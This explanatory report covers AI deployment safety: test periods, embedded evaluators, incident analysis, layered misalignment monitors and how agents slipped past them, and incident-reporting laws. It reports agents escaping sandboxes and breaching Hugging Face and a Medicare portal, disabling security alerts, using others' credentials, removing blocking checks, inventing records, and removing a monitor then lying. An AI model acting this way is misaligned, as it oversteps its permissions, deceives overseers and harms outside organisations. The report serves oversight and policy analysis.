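Ordinary software has the last problem too. GitHub's Dependabot tool proposes updates to the outside software packages in a project. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) reports that Dependabot now waits at least three days after a new version appears before proposing it. A review of 21 well-known attacks found that people had caught the malicious versions within hours, so a short wait would have avoided most of them. But Carlin Cherry, who works on Dependabot, says the delay does little against dormant backdoors.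 The delay doesn't apply to fixes for known security holes, because waiting would leave projects exposed to a flaw attackers already know about. AI developers need a similar exception for urgent repairs.

Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is the usual remedy when a release goes wrong. The developer has to keep the old model ready and check that it still works with any tools or data formats that have changed. Changing the system prompt is faster, as OpenAI found, but the new prompt is another change that hardly anyone has tested. Rollback doesn't work at all for published weights, and it can't undo what an agent has already done, such as making a payment or sending an email. For agents, limits on each action therefore matter more than the speed of the rollback.

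### Minimum test periods

Launch dates tend to cut testing short, and a fixed minimum testing period would protect against this. miclchen collects the existing norms in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods, and AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long before its release on 7 August 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

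These norms concern release to the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. If the developer's staff can use a model during the wait, they can use it to build its successor. By the time the public gets the thoroughly tested model, the company is relying on a newer, less tested one.

Anthropic has announced delays at several stages, from training to release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. The company had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.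 WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

Under the new rule, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei wants to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The rule is narrower than a test period because it restricts one use of the model and doesn't specify what testers must do during the wait.

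How much a waiting period holds researchers back depends on how often new models appear. If a developer finishes one every 60 days, a 14-day wait still leaves researchers 46 days to use the newest model, while a 60-day wait would always keep them one model behind. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. This is a strong reason for applying the same rule to everyone, and he is asking for legislation.

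Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company is the only source for the original training date, and it decides when it is satisfied enough to start. It also decides which work counts as alignment, security or safety, and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The article adds that Anthropic's current products hardly suffered, since it released new models in September and November. It accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic says the postponement freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues, but without any measure of severity, that count is little evidence of how much safer its systems became.

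*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that outsiders could check. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint's weights, and staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. A legislature would set the period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90 because faults involving long tasks, memory or many agents take longer to find. The rule would apply only to models that were above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model in their family to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

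The developer could keep training during the wait. Wang considered blocking training as well, but thinks this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let improved training methods pile up unused, so progress might jump after the wait.

The hash prevents a developer from testing one checkpoint and using another. But if testers find a fault on the ninth day, the repaired model has different weights and therefore a different hash, so the ten-day wait starts again. A developer in a hurry may then prefer to patch the system prompt or leave a minor fault alone. Wang mentions that time spent on a sufficiently similar checkpoint could count, but models with similar scores can behave differently under stress. The hash also doesn't cover the prompt, tools or serving software, so a developer could change any of them after the wait without anyone noticing.

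Waiting doesn't guarantee good tests either. A thousand computers can run a thousand tests at once, so extra days hardly matter for short tasks. They help when a fault takes time to develop, when people have to read long transcripts, or when the developer has to repair something. A sensible rule would therefore require both a minimum time and a list of completed tests.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

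An auditor can use a model's hash to confirm that it is the one a developer tested, but not to judge how well it was tested. Outsiders can judge that only if they have access to the tests, the training records and the people who made the decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

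OpenAI had already tried a small version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what it removed on their own.

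OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe the organisations' work.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
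| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics replied that this wasn't what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's Slack messages and only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.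 Von Arx says employees can tell evaluators about things the evaluators are missing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They know the company well but are in dispute with it.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Companies also worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. That is a fair reason for secure devices and redactions but a weaker one for controlling who may talk to whom, since a confidentiality agreement could also cover conversations.

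The terms for publication are better than in the summer trial. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that it refused.

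As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Outsiders would most want to know this in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, where the thresholds and scores are private. Transluce hopes to learn from a follow-up in early 2027 how test results influence release decisions. The assessments are also slow compared with releases. GPT-6.1 Astra was due about a month after its predecessor, while Apollo's work will take four months, so Apollo's reports are more likely to improve OpenAI's procedures than to stop a particular launch.

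## Reporting and correcting differences found in use

Some faults will first appear in use, however carefully a developer tests a model and widens its release. Hardware engineers deal with such faults through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995), a short US Department of Defense handbook on the method, provides for a Failure Review Board and says managers should use failure data promptly to keep the same failure from happening again. Someone must verify every report, and contractors submit reports on standard forms so that others can compare them. Engineers call the system a closed loop because a report stays open until they have shown that the correction works.

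The table shows how the method applies to a model. The last step matters most for pre-release testing, because without it the next candidate could pass with the same fault.

| Step | A failed power supply | A misbehaving model |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Serial number, hours of use, load, symptom | Checkpoint, system prompt, tools, settings, serving software, transcript |
| Reproduce | Run the unit under the same load | Replay the conversation many times, since the fault may appear in only some runs |
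| Find the cause | Open the unit and examine the parts | Change one condition at a time and compare failure rates |
| Correct | Change the part or its supplier | Retrain, edit the prompt, restrict a tool or repair the serving software |
| Verify | Repeat the test on a corrected unit | Repeat the replay, then run the tests that the correction itself requires |
| Change the qualification test | Add the load that caused the failure | Add a test that the faulty version fails |

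OpenAI went through most of these steps with the long-running model that it withdrew from its employees in July 2026. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. When it trained the model to remember them, the model behaved as intended for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and tried the monitor on a small set of recorded sessions. The user decides whether each pause was a false alarm, which is a weak point because the user wants the work finished.

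A developer usually has only a hypothesis about what caused a model's fault. If a model violates an instruction because it has forgotten it, repeating the instruction late in the session should reduce the violations. If the violations fall by half, forgetting probably explains about half of them, and the developer has to keep looking for the cause of the rest.

### Turning an incident into a test

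OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because they also went through Slack. A good test for this problem would vary the instruction and the alert, because repeating the exact instruction would catch little beyond this one failure. For example, testers could tell an agent not to email anyone when a backup system sends its failure notices by email. They would count the runs in which the agent disables notices that the user never mentioned.

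The developer should run the new test on the faulty version first. If that version passes, the test doesn't reproduce the fault, and a pass by the corrected version doesn't show that the fault is fixed. If the faulty version fails once in 20 runs, the corrected version needs about 60 runs without a failure before the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is lower.

One incident may also be a sign of related faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that search for such faults by changing a task, watching what the model does and adapting the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. When a finding reveals a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a fixed test for it. Later models may recognise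 a fixed test, so the developer has to keep writing new variants.

### Where reports come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators and the press.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to detect from users' replies that something went wrong and work out what it was. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if the user reacts. Users notice wrong answers and deleted files, but they give no sign of trouble when they enjoy flattery or believe a false claim that the work is finished.

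Automated monitoring can catch problems that users miss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system. Diario TI says that probes on the model's activations come first because they need little compute. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records to determine whether a person should be alerted.

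The probes may overlook new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that they don't flag. If the probes flag no cases of a new fault, the chance that the reviewing model receives at least one of n cases is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 51 per cent for 14 cases and 95 per cent for 59. Random checks can find a fault that keeps recurring, but they will probably miss one that happens only once.

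METR and Redwood Research found larger gaps when they attacked an earlier version of this system in July and August. Diario TI reports that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off the review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws.

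Privacy limits what a developer can see outside the company. When OpenAI monitors customers' use of its strongest hacking models, it doesn't routinely pass cases to its own human reviewers, though the system can pause a conversation and alert a business customer. OpenAI has agreed to keep no data from some customers, which can leave the monitor with less context. The monitoring doesn't cover one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces. Outside researchers see even less. They can run their own tests, and sometimes they learn of a fault when it harms them, as Hugging Face did.

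### Telling a changed model from changed use

When a rate in use differs from the forecast, the model is only one possible cause. Users may have changed, someone may have edited the system prompt, or the grader may be making more mistakes. Replay can help separate these causes because the developer controls the conversations and the settings.

In an invented example, a developer replays 200,000 conversations before release, and 20 answers falsely claim that work is finished. A month after release, the grader flags 96 of 200,000 real answers. The rise is too large to be due to chance, so the developer changes one condition at a time. People check every flag, and the first four rows of the table count only the cases they confirm.

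| What the developer measures | Cases per 100,000 | Change | What the change reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, old conversations, old system prompt | 10 | | The forecast |
| Tested model, new conversations, old system prompt | 16 | × 1.6 | Users |
| Tested model, new conversations, new system prompt | 40 | × 2.5 | Instructions |
| Real answers, confirmed cases | 40 | × 1.0 | Model or serving system |
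| Real answers, all flags | 48 | × 1.2 | Grader's false alarms |

The four factors multiply to 4.8, which accounts for the whole difference between the forecast and observed rates. The model hasn't changed, so retraining it would be the wrong fix. If the confirmed rate in real use had been 80, the unexplained factor of 2 would have pointed to a problem with the weights or the serving system. The developer could then compare checksums and token probabilities.

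These factors are uncertain because the counts are small. The factor for users comes from 20 and 32 cases, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 2.8, so the difference could be due to chance. The range for instructions is about 1.7 to 3.8, so the new prompt almost certainly made things worse.

The split can also depend on the order of the steps. The new prompt may do harm only in the new conversations, for instance if it is meant to keep answers short and users have started to request long reports. To check this, the developer tests the missing combination, old conversations with the new prompt. If the rate stays at 10, neither change causes the fault by itself.

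The developer also has to run the grader again on known failures, in case it has begun to miss more of them. The timing of the difference also helps identify its cause. If the confirmed rate was already 40 on the first day, before anyone edited the prompt, the forecast was wrong from the start, and the test environment is a likely cause, as it was in OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast.

### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

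After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by running the agents' recorded behaviour through it. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI says it believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

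The replay is good evidence that the monitors recognise this attack early, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise future ones, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened when they expanded the system. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a check of the replay and that OpenAI gives no detection rates.

It also doesn't show how much the monitors have improved. Much of the 30 hours may come from turning monitoring on, since OpenAI hadn't monitored the hacking tests in July. Running the old monitors on the same record would show how much. Recorded agents also can't respond to a defence, whereas live agents might have looked for another route if staff had blocked one after the alert.

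An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on call in June did not. False alarms make inaction more likely, and they have led OpenAI to restrict which alerts can wake staff. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, while alerts from most other traffic wait until working hours. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation and began on a Saturday. If alerts from evaluations also have to wait, one raised late on Friday might have waited until Monday, the day the attack ended. OpenAI is still working on the automatic pause for unanswered alerts, which would close this gap.

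The escape on 20 September is better evidence because it wasn't a rehearsal. A person began reviewing the alert within three minutes. Staff took about two and a half hours to end the run, but at that pace they could still have stopped the July agents with more than a day to spare.

### Who must be told, and when

An incident can also create legal duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. The table compares these deadlines with those in two American state laws and in the much older US rules for medical devices.

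| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
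| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |
| US medical device rules, for manufacturers | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if preventing substantial harm requires urgent action |

Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, the reporting period starts when the incident is discovered.

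The device rules allow more time but cover more events. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must also report, so the FDA doesn't depend entirely on the company whose product failed. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's systems but injures nobody. AI laws could adopt the device rule, because near misses reveal faults while they are still easy to correct.

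### What delay costs

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The government therefore learned of the access between 72 and 101 days after it happened, depending on the day in June. At least 32 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and between 10 and 40 more passed before it told anyone in government. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI found out would have shortened the second delay but not the first, which only better monitoring could have reduced. It is also unclear whether any of the AI deadlines in the table applied, because New York's law wasn't yet in force and access without injury might not have counted in California.

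Because OpenAI did not tell the people responsible for the portal what it knew until 10 September, they could not use that information before then to check which records the agents had reached, replace exposed passwords or close the way in. The delay in detection may also have hurt OpenAI, because its agents entered the portal before they attacked Hugging Face in July. Prompt discovery would have given the company another warning that its containment was failing.

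The delay also hurt Hugging Face, which had already brought in the FBI by the time the two companies spoke, around 20 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Other organisations had reason to want a quick call too. Axios reports that the agents also reached the environment of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service.

A developer that needs time to investigate can still warn the affected organisation privately before it has a full explanation. It can tell the organisation when the access happened, which account the agent used and what the agent did, then explain the cause later. The developer can publish a report once the security hole is repaired, because publishing earlier can help attackers.

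### Sharing records between developers

A fault in one company's agents may well exist in another's, but developers have no shared record of such faults. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

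Those percentages mean about 14 explained causes and seven identified models. Another developer trying to reproduce an incident would usually have to guess the first item on a FRACAS form. The list includes only incidents that became public, so the true median delay could be longer, and undisclosed incidents may differ from those listed.

The new state laws will help only a little. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and, starting in 2027, will publish annual summaries that combine the cases and leave out names. This protects trade secrets and may encourage honest reports, but it leaves out the details of individual incidents that engineers need to build tests.

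Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally when it disclosed the incidents in September 2026. It now publishes cases of misbehaviour under a reporting framework so that outsiders can examine the evidence, but it still chooses which cases to publish.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Their definition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, covers "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's controls, even if nobody is hurt, so it would include many cases that California's law leaves out. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report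 within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. It went to committee and hasn't become law.

Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, suggests recording AI incidents in a similar way to the public catalogue of software flaws, which numbers each flaw so everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. A record of an AI incident would need more detail, including the checkpoint, system prompt, tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts. Developers could remove customers' data and describe a dangerous technique only to one another.

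Even a complete record of incidents wouldn't show which model is safest unless developers also reported how many tasks each model performed. Ten incidents in a million agent tasks is a rate a thousand times as high as ten in a billion. The FDA publishes its device reports in a searchable database but warns that the reports can't be used to establish how often a device fails, partly because nobody knows how often people used it.
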